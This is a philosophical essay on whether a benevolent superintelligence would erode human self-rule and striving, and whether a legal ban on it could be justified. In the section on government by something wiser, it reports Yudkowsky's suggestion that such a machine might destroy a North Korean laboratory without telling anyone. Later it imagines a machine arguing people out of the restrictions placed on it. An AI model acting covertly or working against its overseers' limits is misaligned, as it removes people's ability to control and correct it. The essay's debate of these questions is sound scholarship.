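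Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, applies the comparison with muscles to moral judgment. She distinguishes two views of ethics. On the "final" view, there is one correct answer to how people should live, and somebody could in principle discover it. On the "work in progress" view, which she holds, the answers keep changing as people learn to live together, so the process of asking matters at least as much as the answer. A superintelligence that settled the question for everyone would end that process. People would take what she calls, borrowing from William James, a "moral holiday", and might be unable to return from it.

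She sees an early form of the problem in a training method called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people value from their behavior. Such a system is likely to reinforce the status quo, because an isolated act of civil disobedience hardly shows up in the data. Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat, which Samuel mentions for a different reason, is the kind of act it could miss. If people also relied on the system for moral guidance, fewer might recognize that a rule was unjust.

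Delacroix acknowledges that this would not much alarm someone who believes moral questions have final answers. Such a person might miss exercising their own judgment but would welcome the results. Her prediction that moral judgment would wither is also a conjecture. The endoscopists who detected fewer growths after working with AI may have lost a visual skill, but nobody knows whether the ability to judge fairness or cruelty fades in the same way. Most people practise moral judgment constantly, in quarrels with friends and in bringing up children, and would lose it only if they asked the machine about these things too.

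Delacroix does not think the loss is inevitable either. She proposes that designers build systems to regularly jolt users out of their moral habits, for instance by making them more aware of the people their decisions affect. This resembles the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish experiment. An always-correct adviser therefore threatens Raz's first condition only if people use it constantly and its designers do nothing to keep them thinking.

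### Government by something wiser

The collective version of the argument predates computers. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville feared that democracies might fall under a new, mild kind of despotism. He imagined an immense power that secures its citizens' pleasures, meets their needs and manages their main concerns. It would resemble a parent, except that it would try to keep them children forever. He asked whether it might end by sparing them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

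Tocqueville did not expect elections to solve the problem. Citizens would come out of their dependence just long enough to choose a master and then go back to it. He thought people who had given up managing their own affairs would lose the ability to choose their rulers well. The same could happen if voters decided every four years whether to keep a superintelligence in office. The arrangement would be formally democratic, but citizens who had stopped thinking about public questions would have little basis for judging how well the machine answered them.

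In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill attacks the common saying that a good despot would provide the best government. Such a despot would need to be all-seeing as well as good, and Mill supposes for argument's sake that one exists. He then asks what sort of people could develop under such a ruler. They would have no say in their collective fate, so they would have little reason to inform themselves about it or to feel responsible for one another. A benevolent superintelligence might meet Mill's description, which no king could have done, so his objection is more relevant to it than to any ruler of his own time.

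In her essay, Samuel asks whether anyone should build an "AI god" even if it were perfectly aligned, meaning it reliably did what people really wanted. She begins with a story from the Talmud about two first-century rabbis. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with the other sages on a point of law, and a voice from heaven announces that he is right. Rabbi Yoshua replies that the Torah is not in heaven. The majority must decide the law, so the sages overrule Eliezer. Samuel then puts her question about AI to the rabbis' modern namesakes, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio.

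Yudkowsky sides with his namesake. He wants a safe superintelligence eventually, partly because he sees no other way for humanity to settle other solar systems before the sun dies. He would want it to follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew everything the machine knew. When Samuel asked whether he would let it decide to drop a bomb, he was broadly comfortable with that if 80 percent of humanity would be "80 percent coherent" in wanting it. He suggested that if most people would want a particular laboratory in North Korea destroyed, the machine should perhaps destroy it without telling anybody. People would then never get to choose whether to obey a voice that knew better than they did.

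This proposal takes what people want seriously but gives them almost no control. Using a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, Wall discusses a similar case in which a person always gets what he would have chosen, and gets it because he would have chosen it, but cannot himself determine whether he gets it. His life may suit him perfectly, yet Wall thinks it lacks something that living on one's own terms requires. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, moreover, the machine would follow the choices of better-informed people who do not exist. Samuel also worries that a superintelligence might act for the whole world permanently, so that anyone who disagreed with the extrapolated majority would have nowhere to go.

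Bengio agrees with Rabbi Yoshua. He says human values come from emotion, empathy and compassion as well as reason, so a godlike intelligence could not discover from outside what people should want. When Samuel asked about building in coherent extrapolated volition, Bengio answered, "I'm not willing to let go of that sovereignty."

Bengio's first reason, like Delacroix's, depends on a contested claim about values, and would fail if moral questions had answers that a machine could find. Rabbi Yoshua's position does not depend on that claim, because he denies that the voice from heaven has the authority to impose its answer, even though the answer is right. Political philosophers disagree in a similar way about democracy. Some value it because it tends to produce good decisions, which implies that a superintelligence ought to replace it. Others value it because citizens share power as equals,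 which a better decision-maker cannot do for them.

In *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* (2011), an essay for The New Atlantis, Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman apply the worry to libertarians, many of whom welcome advanced AI. They discuss the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's suggestion that people may need an "AI Nanny" because machines will know better than they do what is good for them. Keiper and Schulman think this would make individual liberty meaningless, since libertarianism assumes that only human beings are rational. But adults don't lose the right to run their own lives when they meet somebody more rational, and it is hard to see why a machine should change that.

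Their example of a robot babysitter is more convincing. A child asks for ice cream, and the robot has instructions to grant requests and prevent harm. To be sure of acting well, it would have to settle questions about nutrition, child development and how far to indulge a sad child. A request to climb a tree is harder to judge, because children may need to take physical risks to grow up. Keiper and Schulman take such dilemmas to be a permanent part of moral life. One can add that a child who always had an infallible nanny would get very little practice at dealing with them.

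### The kindly master

The arguments so far concern what happens when people follow a superintelligence or when it acts for them. Philip Pettit's account of freedom suggests that people might lose freedom even if neither happened. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defends freedom as non-domination. His central example is a slave whose kindly master never beats him and lets him do whatever he likes. The slave is still unfree, because he lives as he does only by his master's permission. He also has reason to watch his master's moods and keep him pleased, while free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

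The essay *On visions of a good future for humanity* describes a superintelligence with the potential to take over every decision that shapes civilisation or an individual's fate. On Pettit's account, that potential alone can be enough to end people's freedom. If nobody could check the machine's power, people would stop being free on the day someone switched it on, even if they never asked it for advice and it never interfered with them.

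But a benevolent superintelligence is controllable by assumption, so someone must be able to check it. If a single company or government controls it, the people in charge become the masters, and everyone else depends on their goodwill. If citizens control it through laws and elected bodies, Pettit has much less to object to, since he holds that a state need not dominate people who share equal control over it. But that control would have to be real, and citizens might find it hard to supervise a system whose reasoning they could not follow, even if they had the legal power to turn it off.

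Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that the kindly master's slave is as unfree as Pettit thinks, because they hold that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is. On their view, if a master is extremely unlikely to interfere, his slave has lost little freedom, though slavery may wrong him in other ways. A reliably benevolent machine would likewise be almost no threat to freedom. Pettit replies that the slave's freedom should not depend on someone else's character, however good. It is a separate question whether people who reject perfectionism could accept non-domination as a reason for a ban.

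### A machine that holds back

The main reply to all these arguments is that designers could build the machine to leave decisions to people. Samuel bases this idea on what the theologian John Hick called "epistemic distance". Hick thought that God stays partly out of human affairs because people could not otherwise develop their own agency and moral character. A superintelligence could likewise cure diseases and prevent wars while leaving people to decide how they want to live.

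Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, which studies how to align AI with what people value, proposes a simple version. Developers would train the system to recognise hard choices and say "I don't know". Chang expects such a system to "systematically fall silent" and ask people to decide, and she approves. She thinks letting AI make most of our important decisions is a terrible idea, because we would lose our sensitivity to what matters.

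Samuel asks whether a machine that is silent on most of the important questions has solved alignment. Perhaps it has not, but its silence would be good for self-rule, because those are the questions people most need to decide for themselves. A more serious problem is that Edelman's rule covers only choices without a best answer. Other questions may have an answer that the machine knows and the people concerned do not, such as whether a particular tax would reduce poverty or whether a couple's marriage is likely to last.

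Pettit's objection also applies to some versions of this reply. A machine that could take over but chooses not to is another kindly master. Even if its designers gave it a gentle character, people would still be relying on its forbearance. The designers would do better to build a machine that cannot act without permission. It might only answer questions, for example, and have no direct control over weapons, factories or banks, while elected bodies kept the power to shut it down. People would then have a real check on its power, but its help would come more slowly in an emergency. They would also have to resist if the machine tried to talk them out of the restrictions, and it could probably argue better than any of them.

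### Deferring by choice

Even a machine with no power to act could end up making most decisions, because people might do what it recommended. Samuel notes that some researchers expect superintelligence to make major decisions through humans who feel compelled to defer to its judgment. People could keep the right to reject its advice but have no good reason to do so. A minister who rejected its advice on a flood defence would have to explain any deaths that followed. Voters would tend to prefer politicians who listened to it, and after a while parliament might do little more than approve its proposals.

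Deference is not always a loss of self-rule. People follow doctors and maps without feeling that they have surrendered their lives. Raz's "service conception" of authority explains why. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur 2024) contrasts it with Robert Wolff's claim that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. According to Raz, an authority is legitimate when people act more successfully on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgment. A superintelligence could meet this test on nearly every subject. But Raz adds that getting the matter right must also be more important than deciding it for oneself. This is true of the dose of a medicine, but much less plausible of the choice of a husband or religion.

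Some people might still choose to follow the machine in everything. Wall distinguishes two ideas of an autonomous life, and their lives would fit only the first. It requires only that people freely choose the life they lead. The second, which Wall adopts, requires them to go on making their own decisions. He illustrates this with Mill's discussion of Mormon women who freely entered polygamous marriages that Mill regarded as a form of slavery. On Wall's view, these women did not lead autonomous lives, even though they had chosen them. A follower of the machine is better off than these women because she can stop whenever she likes, but if she never does, she may still make very few decisions of her own.

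Designers could try to prevent this by having the machine refuse to answer some questions. It might decline to tell a young man which career would suit him, on the ground that he should work it out himself. But then the machine would be acting as an AI Nanny with different rules, deciding which choices he must make alone even though he had thought about it and wanted help. If he controlled the setting instead, he could turn the refusals off.

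So no design can both respect people's choices and guarantee that they keep choosing. A supporter of the ban can reply that people should bind themselves before the machine exists, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the sirens. A democratic vote for a ban could be an act of collective self-rule, meant to keep people able to govern themselves. However, Ulysses also stopped his sailors' ears with wax, so they had no chance to hear the song. A ban would likewise deny the choice to citizens who had weighed the danger to their self-rule and wanted the machine anyway.

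## Whether the value of striving could justify a legal ban

Joseph Raz believes the state should help people live well and need not protect worthless ways of life, but he opposes punishing people merely because they live badly. A perfectionist can therefore accept the fourth premise of the case for a ban, that the state may promote a contested good such as striving, but reject the fifth, that it may do so by prohibition.

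### Raz's limit on coercion

Raz sets no limit in principle on the moral goals a state may pursue, but he limits the means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* (2006) explains, he wants governments to create valuable options and eliminate "repugnant" ones, because people need good options to direct their own lives. Coercion damages the self-direction that the government is trying to promote. Prison takes away most of a person's options, including family life, work and politics. Milder coercion also subjects one person to another's will, and Raz thinks it expresses disrespect even when it has little effect on the person's life.

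Raz makes an exception for harm. John Stuart Mill held that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Raz would also let it coerce people to prevent harm to themselves, and he understands harm as damage to autonomy. A thief takes options away from his victims, so stopping him can leave people with more autonomy overall. Punishing a man who wastes his life without harming anybody reduces his autonomy and increases nobody else's.

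*The Limits of Law* questions whether coercion always does so much damage. The footballer Jermaine Pennant played in England's top division while wearing an electronic tag as part of his sentence for a drink-driving offence, and he still had plenty of worthwhile things to do. A fine for smoking could cost a smoker less than the tobacco tax it replaced. Raz can reply that, by social convention, coercion symbolises contempt whatever its effects in a particular case. But he allows exceptions, such as forcibly stopping someone from stepping in front of a car, and it is hard to say which laws are exceptions.

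The long prison terms in Sanders and Casar's proposal are the kind of coercion that worries Raz most. Fining companies and confiscating their chips would worry him much less, since a company has no life of its own to direct. But a company that expected superintelligence to make it enormously rich might pay the fine and build it anyway.

### Whether losing autonomy counts as harm

Raz writes that depriving people of opportunities is a way of harming them, and that frustrating their projects can be too. A supporter of the ban could argue that superintelligence would do both, for example by taking away a medical researcher's chance to find a cure that patients still need, perhaps after she had worked on it for decades. If this is harm, Raz's principle lets the state stop the people who would cause it.

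But if every frustrated project counts as a harm, most inventions are harmful. Photography must have frustrated many portrait painters. Joel Feinberg, who also defends a version of the harm principle, avoids this result by counting a setback as harm only if it is wrongful. He does not think a rival wrongs a firm by driving it out of business with a better product. A benevolent superintelligence would be a better product than almost anything people sell, so on Feinberg's view its builders would not have wronged the researcher.

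On Raz's account of autonomy, people need an adequate range of good options, but they can lose one and still have enough. This suggests that to justify coercion, a supporter of the ban would have to show that superintelligence would leave people with too few worthwhile options or destroy their ability to choose among them.

This makes self-rule a better basis for the ban than achievement. Losing individual self-rule would be a harm in Raz's sense because it is a loss of autonomy, whereas losing achievement would be a harm only if so many projects disappeared that the remaining choices were trivial. People who still had friends, children, religion and difficult games might achieve much less than we do, but Raz's principle would not let the state coerce anyone to prevent that.

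*The Limits of Law* also questions whether coercion against harmless conduct always reduces autonomy. It compares some bad options to branches a tree surgeon removes so the rest of the tree can flourish. Serious gambling, for example, may draw people away from the families and jobs they care about most. Removing the temptation could leave them better able to live as they want, even if their gambling harmed nobody else. Someone might defend a ban on superintelligence in the same way if they think people could not resist asking it to make all their decisions.

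The comparison is weak because a superintelligence would do much more good than a casino. The philosopher David Lewis describes a "mixture problem", in which a state cannot suppress error without also suppressing the truth mixed with it. A ban on superintelligence would likewise remove the cures along with the tempting adviser, and people who died for lack of those cures would lose all their options.

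### Perfectionists who allow more

Steven Wall, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism, suspects that Mill gave individual liberty too much priority. He suggests that a government with a duty to promote good lives might do better to pass a law against dangerous drugs if the law would save many people from ruining their lives and interfere with the individuality of only a few.

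A supporter of the ban could make a similar calculation, since few people build AI systems and billions might stop striving. But drug addiction ruins lives by almost anyone's standards, while people who let a superintelligence do their work would be healthy and rich, and many would be happy.

Wall also proposes a restricted form of neutrality, which makes the ban harder to defend. Under it, a state that promotes the good should be neutral in its support between two ideals of life when reason cannot rank them and both have followers in the society. A life of strenuous research and a life of friendship and contemplation may be such a pair. If so, a perfectionist government that followed Wall's principle could not ban superintelligence to favour the researchers. Supporters of the ban would need to show that the easier life is worse, which is harder than showing that it lacks one good thing.

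George Sher, another perfectionist, argues in *Beyond Neutrality* (1997) that a truly neutral state would needlessly cut its citizens off from important goods. He rejects the complaint that governments manipulate people when they use incentives to steer them towards better lives. Every government affects what its citizens want and the consequences of their choices, whether it means to or not. Sher concludes that a government does not reduce autonomy any further just by producing these effects on purpose.

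This argument helps supporters of a ban, because a government that permitted superintelligence would also change what people want, probably far more than any arts subsidy does. But Sher's point depends on the influence being unavoidable, and a government can easily avoid imprisoning engineers, even though it cannot avoid affecting incentives. His argument therefore supports a subsidy for difficult work much better than it supports a prohibition.

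Will Kymlicka argues that no life goes better when a person leads it by values she does not endorse, which is a problem for any perfectionist who wants to use coercion. If he is right, a cleaner who would gladly hand her job to a machine would gain nothing from a law that kept her in it. Even if the ban only preserved the conditions for worthwhile effort, she might feel that it kept her in the part of her life she most wanted to leave.

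### Moderate perfectionism and duties to promote the good

Joseph Chan proposed *moderate perfectionism* in 2000 as a way for the state to promote good lives without adopting a complete theory of the good life. Officials would rely on particular judgments that almost everyone accepts, such as that friendship makes life better. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, adds that these judgments need to be true only of "most, if not all, people", since friendship may not improve a hermit's life. In a later essay, *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*, Mang includes both perseverance and leisure among the goods whose value is hard to deny.

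A moderate perfectionist could therefore support striving, but would have trouble supporting a ban. The third premise of the case for a ban is that striving outweighs the leisure and health that a superintelligence would bring. Moderate perfectionists avoid such rankings because citizens disagree about them. The philosopher Gerald Gaus gives the example of smoking, where people may all value both health and pleasure but disagree about how much health to give up for the pleasure of a cigarette.

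Mang also prefers gentler methods. He admits that subsidies involve some coercion, since governments pay for them with taxes, but he thinks a moderate perfectionist can do without measures that directly force people to act, even compulsory education. He expects most coercive measures to work badly. A supporter of the ban might persuade him that this one would work, but would still have to supply the missing ranking.

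Wall is puzzled that Chan thinks perfectionism should take this moderate form. Wall thinks a perfectionist can start from a complete theory of the good and still treat opponents civilly. Mang replies that citizens will not agree on any such theory, however politely its supporters present it. Most arguments for the ban would face this problem if they relied on Bradford's or Hurka's theory of why difficulty is good, because few voters have considered these theories and many philosophers reject them.

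Collis Tahzib goes further, arguing in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism* (2019) that governments have a duty to promote good lives, not just permission to do so. Matthew Kramer had compared governments that try to improve their citizens to a village busybody who hands out homemade fudge to encourage proper behaviour. Tahzib replies that this comparison assumes what Kramer needs to prove. The busybody is meddling because her neighbours' lives are none of her business, but if the state has a duty to help people flourish, it isn't meddling when it does so.

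In *A Perfectionist Theory of Justice* (2022), Tahzib combines perfectionism with public reason. John Rawls imagined that reasonable citizens accept freedom, equality and fairness. Tahzib imagines that they also accept the value of moral, intellectual and artistic excellence. The state could then justify support for universities and orchestras to every reasonable citizen, even though that support promotes a view of the good life.

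If Tahzib is right, a government that let human excellence die out would be neglecting a duty. But a citizen can value intellectual excellence and still think that a cure for cancer matters more, or that a superintelligent tutor would help people become excellent. Critics can also object that Tahzib secures agreement too easily. He conceives of reasonable citizens as people who value excellence, so a real citizen who sees no value in it does not count as a dissenter.

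### Milder measures than a ban

Even a perfectionist who accepts coercion has to explain why a ban is necessary. A government that allowed superintelligence could still pay people to do difficult work, reserve certain offices for humans, or restrict what the machine may do. Mang (2015), in *Beyond Public Reason Liberalism*, observes that no liberal state has avoided perfectionist policies in areas such as drugs, culture and education, so some of these measures would have precedents.

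A government could use subsidies to preserve difficult work, for example by funding mathematicians who work unaided or workshops where people build furniture by hand. Nobody would have to take part, and the only coercion would be taxation. But subsidies would not make these people needed, because everyone else could still get theorems and furniture from a superintelligence.

A law requiring judges, jurors and legislators to be human would ensure that some people were still needed, and would help to protect collective self-rule. However, a judge could copy a machine's opinion. Parliament might require judges to write down their own reasons before consulting the machine, but it would be hard to catch those who cheated. There are also few such offices, and reserving them would not help a carpenter whose customers had all bought machine-made tables.

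Limits on use could do more. Suppose the machine were allowed to cure diseases and predict earthquakes but not to publish mathematical proofs or write novels. Mathematicians would again be the only source of new theorems, and patients would still get their medicine, but some theorems would arrive decades later or never. Any policy that keeps people needed for their results has to withhold those results from others until people produce them. A total ban would also withhold the cures, which is a great deal to give up to protect mathematicians.

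A supporter of the ban can reply that such limits would not last. Once the machine existed, every unmet need would be a reason to relax them. If a child's treatment turned out to depend on an unproved theorem, her parents would ask why the machine was not allowed to prove it, and few politicians would want to defend the limit. Politicians would find it easier to refuse such requests if nobody had built a machine that could help.

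This is the best argument that a ban is necessary, but it depends on a prediction about politics. Sports authorities have forbidden performance-enhancing drugs for decades, even though the drugs work and some athletes cheat. The pressure to use a superintelligence would be far greater because lives would depend on it. But a total ban would face the same pressure, especially if people knew how to build a safe machine. Legislators who could not resist the parents might not resist all the patients who wanted the ban lifted.

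Some people will also find limits on use artificial, because mathematicians would be needed only while the law stopped the machine from doing mathematics. A total ban would have the same effect across the whole economy if people knew how to build a benevolent superintelligence. Doctors, engineers and farmers would then be needed partly because the law banned a machine that could do their work.

### Whom a ban would coerce

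A good-life ban would directly coerce only the people who wanted to build, fund or run a superintelligence. It would not punish anyone for being idle, just as closing cigarette factories does not punish smokers. Ordinary citizens would keep the options they have today, which for many people are enough for an autonomous life.

A law can burden people who face no punishment under it. An engineer who had to stop working on superintelligence could find other interesting work, while a woman with a fatal disease might lose the only treatment that could save her. Her loss would be much greater, even though the ban wouldn't forbid anything she could do herself. The state would be stopping someone who is willing to help her, which goes further than declining to help her itself.

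It also matters why the state coerces the builders. If they were about to injure bystanders, stopping them would be ordinary law enforcement. If the only people affected were customers who wanted a superintelligence, the state would be punishing the builders to protect those customers from their own choice. Supporters of the ban therefore have a stronger argument when they point to people who want to keep striving and would lose the chance because of what others built.

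### Three bans in court

Courts have had to decide whether the state may forbid consenting adults to do something mainly on grounds of dignity or morality. The legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen thinks it sometimes may. *The Limits of Law* describes his discussion of *State v. Brown*, in which a man beat his wife at her own request, supposedly to cure her alcoholism. Dan-Cohen thinks the court was right to convict him even if the beatings did help her, because they insulted her dignity. His argument resembles Raz's claim that coercion expresses contempt whatever its effects, but Dan-Cohen is defending the use of criminal law for more than preventing harm.

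In 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began earning money by letting customers in discotheques throw him onto an air bed. He wore protective clothing and did it willingly. The mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned one of the events, and a court in Versailles annulled the ban because the mayor had shown no threat to public order there. In 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, restored the ban. The court held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, so a mayor may forbid an activity that offends dignity even where local circumstances give no other reason.

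The company gave up organising the events, and Wackenheim was left without work. He argued that there was no work in France for people with dwarfism and that dignity consists in having a job. In *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the UN Human Rights Committee found no violation of his rights. It considered only his discrimination claim, having ruled his other complaints inadmissible. It found the ban objective and reasonable because only people with dwarfism could be thrown, and it accepted that France needed the ban to protect public order, including human dignity.

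The decision shows that a state may sometimes protect dignity against the wishes of the person concerned. *“Dwarf Tossing”, Human Dignity and Individual Agency*, a commentary in Inter Gentes, treats the case as a conflict between dignity and individual agency, and stresses that Wackenheim himself, not the club owner, challenged the ban. Supporters of a good-life ban would agree with France about what the state may do, but many of them share Wackenheim's belief that work gives people dignity. It is also easier to see an indignity in a crowd throwing a man for fun than in a patient accepting a cure from a machine, because the patient is not being treated as an object.

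The second case concerned a "laserdrome" in Bonn run by Omega, a German company. Players used laser devices modelled on sub-machine guns, according to the European Court of Justice's press release *Community law does not preclude the prohibition imposed in Germany* (2004). The city authorities banned games in which players pretended to kill people. Omega, which used equipment from a British company, argued that the ban restricted the free movement of services within Europe. Germany's Federal Administrative Court considered the ban compatible with the constitutional guarantee of human dignity, because the game could encourage players to deny other people's right to respect.

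The European Court of Justice accepted the prohibition in 2004. According to Law and Pluralism's *Omega Spielhallen- und Automatenaufstellungs-GmbH v. Oberbürgermeisterin der Bundesstadt Bonn*, the Court held that European law does not prevent a state from banning such games to protect public order when they violate the dignity guaranteed by its constitution. The Court did not require other member states to share Germany's view of dignity. It also noted that the order covered only games in which players fired at human targets and so went no further than necessary.

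The case for a good-life ban is closer to the German court's concern with how the game affects players' attitudes than to anything in Wackenheim's case. Someone who fears that people living alongside a superintelligence will lose their moral judgment is also worried about their character. But the Bonn order was narrow enough that Omega could still offer other laser games. By that standard, a limit on asking a superintelligence for moral advice would be easier to defend than a ban on superintelligence itself.

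*Lawrence v. Texas*, which the United States Supreme Court decided in 2003, weighs against such a ban. A court had fined John Lawrence and Tyron Garner $200 each under a Texas law that made certain sexual acts a crime only between people of the same sex. The Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of the six, held that a majority's traditional belief that a practice is immoral is not a sufficient reason to prohibit it. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in dissent that this reasoning threatened every law based only on morality.

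The English judge Patrick Devlin defended such laws after a 1957 government report recommended that Britain legalise homosexual acts between consenting men in private. He argued that a shared morality holds a society together, so the society may enforce it in self-defence. A supporter of the ban might say the same about the shared belief that people should work and strive. *The Limits of Law* replies that apartheid South Africa disintegrated, and nobody thinks it had a right to survive. The supporter would have to show both that superintelligence would end a striving society and that such a society is worth preserving.

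If Kennedy's principle applied to superintelligence, a belief that idleness is shameful would not be enough to justify a ban. But Kennedy emphasised that the case involved private conduct between adults, without injury, coercion or prostitution. Building a superintelligence is an industrial project that would affect people who never agreed to it. A machine that outperforms every scientist would change what it means to be a scientist, even for those who never use it, whereas two men's private relationship leaves their neighbours free to live as before. In this respect the case for a ban is stronger than the case for the Texas law, though it then relies more on protecting other people's options than on enforcing morality.

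The bans also differ greatly in the harm they cause. Wackenheim lost his livelihood when France banned his performances, but few other people lost much, and players in Bonn could find another game. A ban on a benevolent superintelligence would deny sick people treatments they could not get anywhere else.

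## The liberal objection that the state may not choose an ideal of life

Raz, Wall and Tahzib disagree about what a state may do to promote good lives, but all three think it may promote them. Many liberals think it may not, because a government should not choose an ideal of life for its citizens. In their view, banning superintelligence to keep people striving is wrong even if nobody is punished under the ban. This is an objection to the fourth premise of the case for a ban, so it applies even if striving is valuable and a superintelligence would end it.

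Imagine a citizen called Elena, who packs orders in a warehouse at night. She wants to be healthy, have free time and eat dinner with her children. She has nothing against ambitious people but has never wanted to be one. A benevolent superintelligence would give her nearly everything she wants, but parliament bans it. A minister tells her that the ban is for her own good, because people live better when they have to work for what they get.

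### Choosing principles without knowing one's own ideals

The best-known liberal argument against such a ban comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. In this imaginary situation, the *original position*, the parties don't know their talents, wealth, generation or conception of the good. They know, however, that they may have religious, moral or cultural commitments that they are not willing to put at risk.

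Rawls considers whether the parties would adopt a principle of perfection. In its strict form, the principle requires society to arrange its institutions to achieve as much excellence as possible in art, science and culture. The parties would refuse, because any of them might turn out to have a faith or way of life that ranked low by this standard, and might then lose freedom for the sake of people who ranked higher. They would agree instead that everyone should have the greatest liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. A party who might turn out to be Elena would therefore not authorise the state to rank research above dinner with the children.

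She might also turn out to be a scientist whose work a superintelligence would make unnecessary. Rawls would protect her freedom to do research, but he would not let her use the state to win a larger share of anything on the ground that research is worth more than other activities. He thinks people who value excellence should join together voluntarily, as believers do in churches.

A liberal can make this objection and still believe that some pursuits are better than others. Rawls writes that "comparisons of intrinsic value can obviously be made", and that one person's work is often clearly better than another's. He objects only to making such comparisons a principle of justice.

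A supporter of the ban would more likely hold the moderate form, in which excellence is one consideration among several. Rawls admits that moderate views are "not easy to argue against". He replies that the parties would still have no basis for agreeing on a standard of excellence, and that officials would apply any such standard unpredictably. He also suspects that people appeal to excellence when they cannot show that anyone's rights are at stake, as when they want to prohibit certain sexual relationships as degrading. One could suspect the same of someone who first opposed superintelligence as dangerous and, once engineers had made it safe, opposed it as bad for the character, although the later argument may still be right.

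Another passage in the book gives the ban much more support. Rawls says that people want "meaningful work in free association with others", that they do not need great wealth for this, and that too much wealth may tempt them to "indulgence and emptiness". He thinks each generation must save enough to secure just institutions for the next, but has no duty to make it rich. His theory therefore obliges nobody to build a superintelligence for the sake of abundance. But a society with no duty to build something may still lack a good reason to imprison those who try. Rawls also says that defining meaningful work is not a problem of justice.

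He also warns that voters can wrong later generations by doing irreversible damage, since the people they harm are not there to object. Building a superintelligence would probably be harder to reverse than banning one. But Elena and the minister disagree about whether a world without striving would be damaged.

### How people can disagree without making a mistake

Rawls came to think that his first book had assumed too much agreement. It described a society in which everybody accepts the same liberal philosophy. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) considers such a society impossible because free people will always hold different *comprehensive doctrines*, or outlooks on life as a whole, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism. Many of these are reasonable, though they cannot all be true.

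He attributes this to what he calls the *burdens of judgment*, the ordinary difficulties that lead careful people to different conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists six, and Elena and the minister could run into every one. The evidence is mixed, as it was with the lottery winners and the endoscopists. "Achievement" is vague, and it isn't obvious whether bringing up three children counts. Even if both value health and effort, they may weigh them differently, and a decade of night shifts may have shaped how Elena weighs them. Serious considerations on each side also make an overall judgment hard. Finally, no society has room for every value.

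If Elena can reject the minister's ideal without reasoning badly, he cannot dismiss her as confused. Rawls concludes that this limits what the state may do to her. Under his *liberal principle of legitimacy*, quoted in *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political*, the state may use political power only in accordance with a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse.

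Rawls gives a veto only to reasonable people, who offer others fair terms, keep to them if others do, and accept the burdens of judgment. A man who wants to legalise murder would not qualify. Elena easily does, since she would let the minister strive as much as he liked.

She also cannot complain just because she lost a vote, since Rawls accepts that a democracy must decide most things by majority. Her complaint is about the reason the minister gave. If he had said that the machine might kill her children, she could have accepted that as a reason even if she thought the risk was tiny. Instead he asks her to accept that effort is worth more than the time she would have spent with her children.

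The objection also applies to individual self-rule, which under Raz's version of the harm principle looked like a better basis for the ban than achievement. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism* (2011) that Raz builds his politics on a controversial doctrine about value, in which autonomy is central. A nun who has vowed obedience thinks she lives well partly because she does not make every decision herself, and could reasonably reject a law designed to keep everyone making their own decisions.

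### Respect and distrust

Rawls's principle needs a justification, because somebody could ask why the state should care whether Elena can accept its reasons. Charles Larmore answers that the state owes her respect as a person who can think and act on reasons. A threat can make people obey without engaging that ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that respect requires coercive or political principles to be "as justifiable to that person as they presumably are to us".

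A good-life ban would threaten developers with punishment, but not Elena, so Larmore's argument applies most directly to an engineer who shares her values and wants to build superintelligence for people like her. The state would have to tell him why it was imprisoning him, and its only reason would be an ideal he rejects. Elena can still appeal to the argument, because officials apply the political principle behind the law to her life as well as to his.

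Perfectionists understand respect differently. They point out that people can revise their ideas about the good, and that a government engages Elena's reason when it gives her sound arguments for a better life. This fairly describes a public debate or an advertising campaign, but it fits a ban less well, because she must obey a ban whether or not she accepts the arguments.

In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong objects that perfectionist laws rest on distrust of the people they are supposed to help. He calls an act paternalistic if it aims to benefit someone and is motivated partly by a negative judgment about her ability to decide well for herself. Even a subsidy for opera can be paternalistic in this sense. The government could have given people the money instead, but presumably expected them to spend it on something worse. Quong thinks such laws deny citizens' equal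 moral status, because they treat some adults as not fully capable of forming and pursuing a conception of the good.

The minister is a clear example, since he has told Elena that he knows better than she does how she should live. He could escape the charge by giving another reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism notes that a state might promote excellence in science or art for its own sake, rather than to improve anyone's life. The minister would then no longer be questioning Elena's judgment, but he would be asking her to give up better health so that mathematicians could prove theorems themselves, which is even harder to justify to her.

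Perfectionists also reply that everyone makes mistakes and that it is no insult to say so. The state routinely overrules people's judgments about justice without treating them as children. But a court overrules a landlord because a tenant has a claim against him. The minister is overruling Elena about what makes her own life go well, where people normally have much more authority. He would need to show that her choice affects others, which is a different argument from saying that the ban is good for her.

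### What the law would express

Nussbaum is more concerned with what perfectionist laws imply about citizens. People's doctrines are bound up with their search for meaning, so a government that publicly denigrates a doctrine suggests that those who hold it "are less worthy than other citizens" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A law can have this effect without coercing anybody, which may be why many people object to an official church that nobody has to attend. If the act banning superintelligence opened by declaring that a life of ease is empty, Elena would have reason to feel insulted even if she had never planned to use the machine. Rawls had a similar worry about citizens' self-respect.

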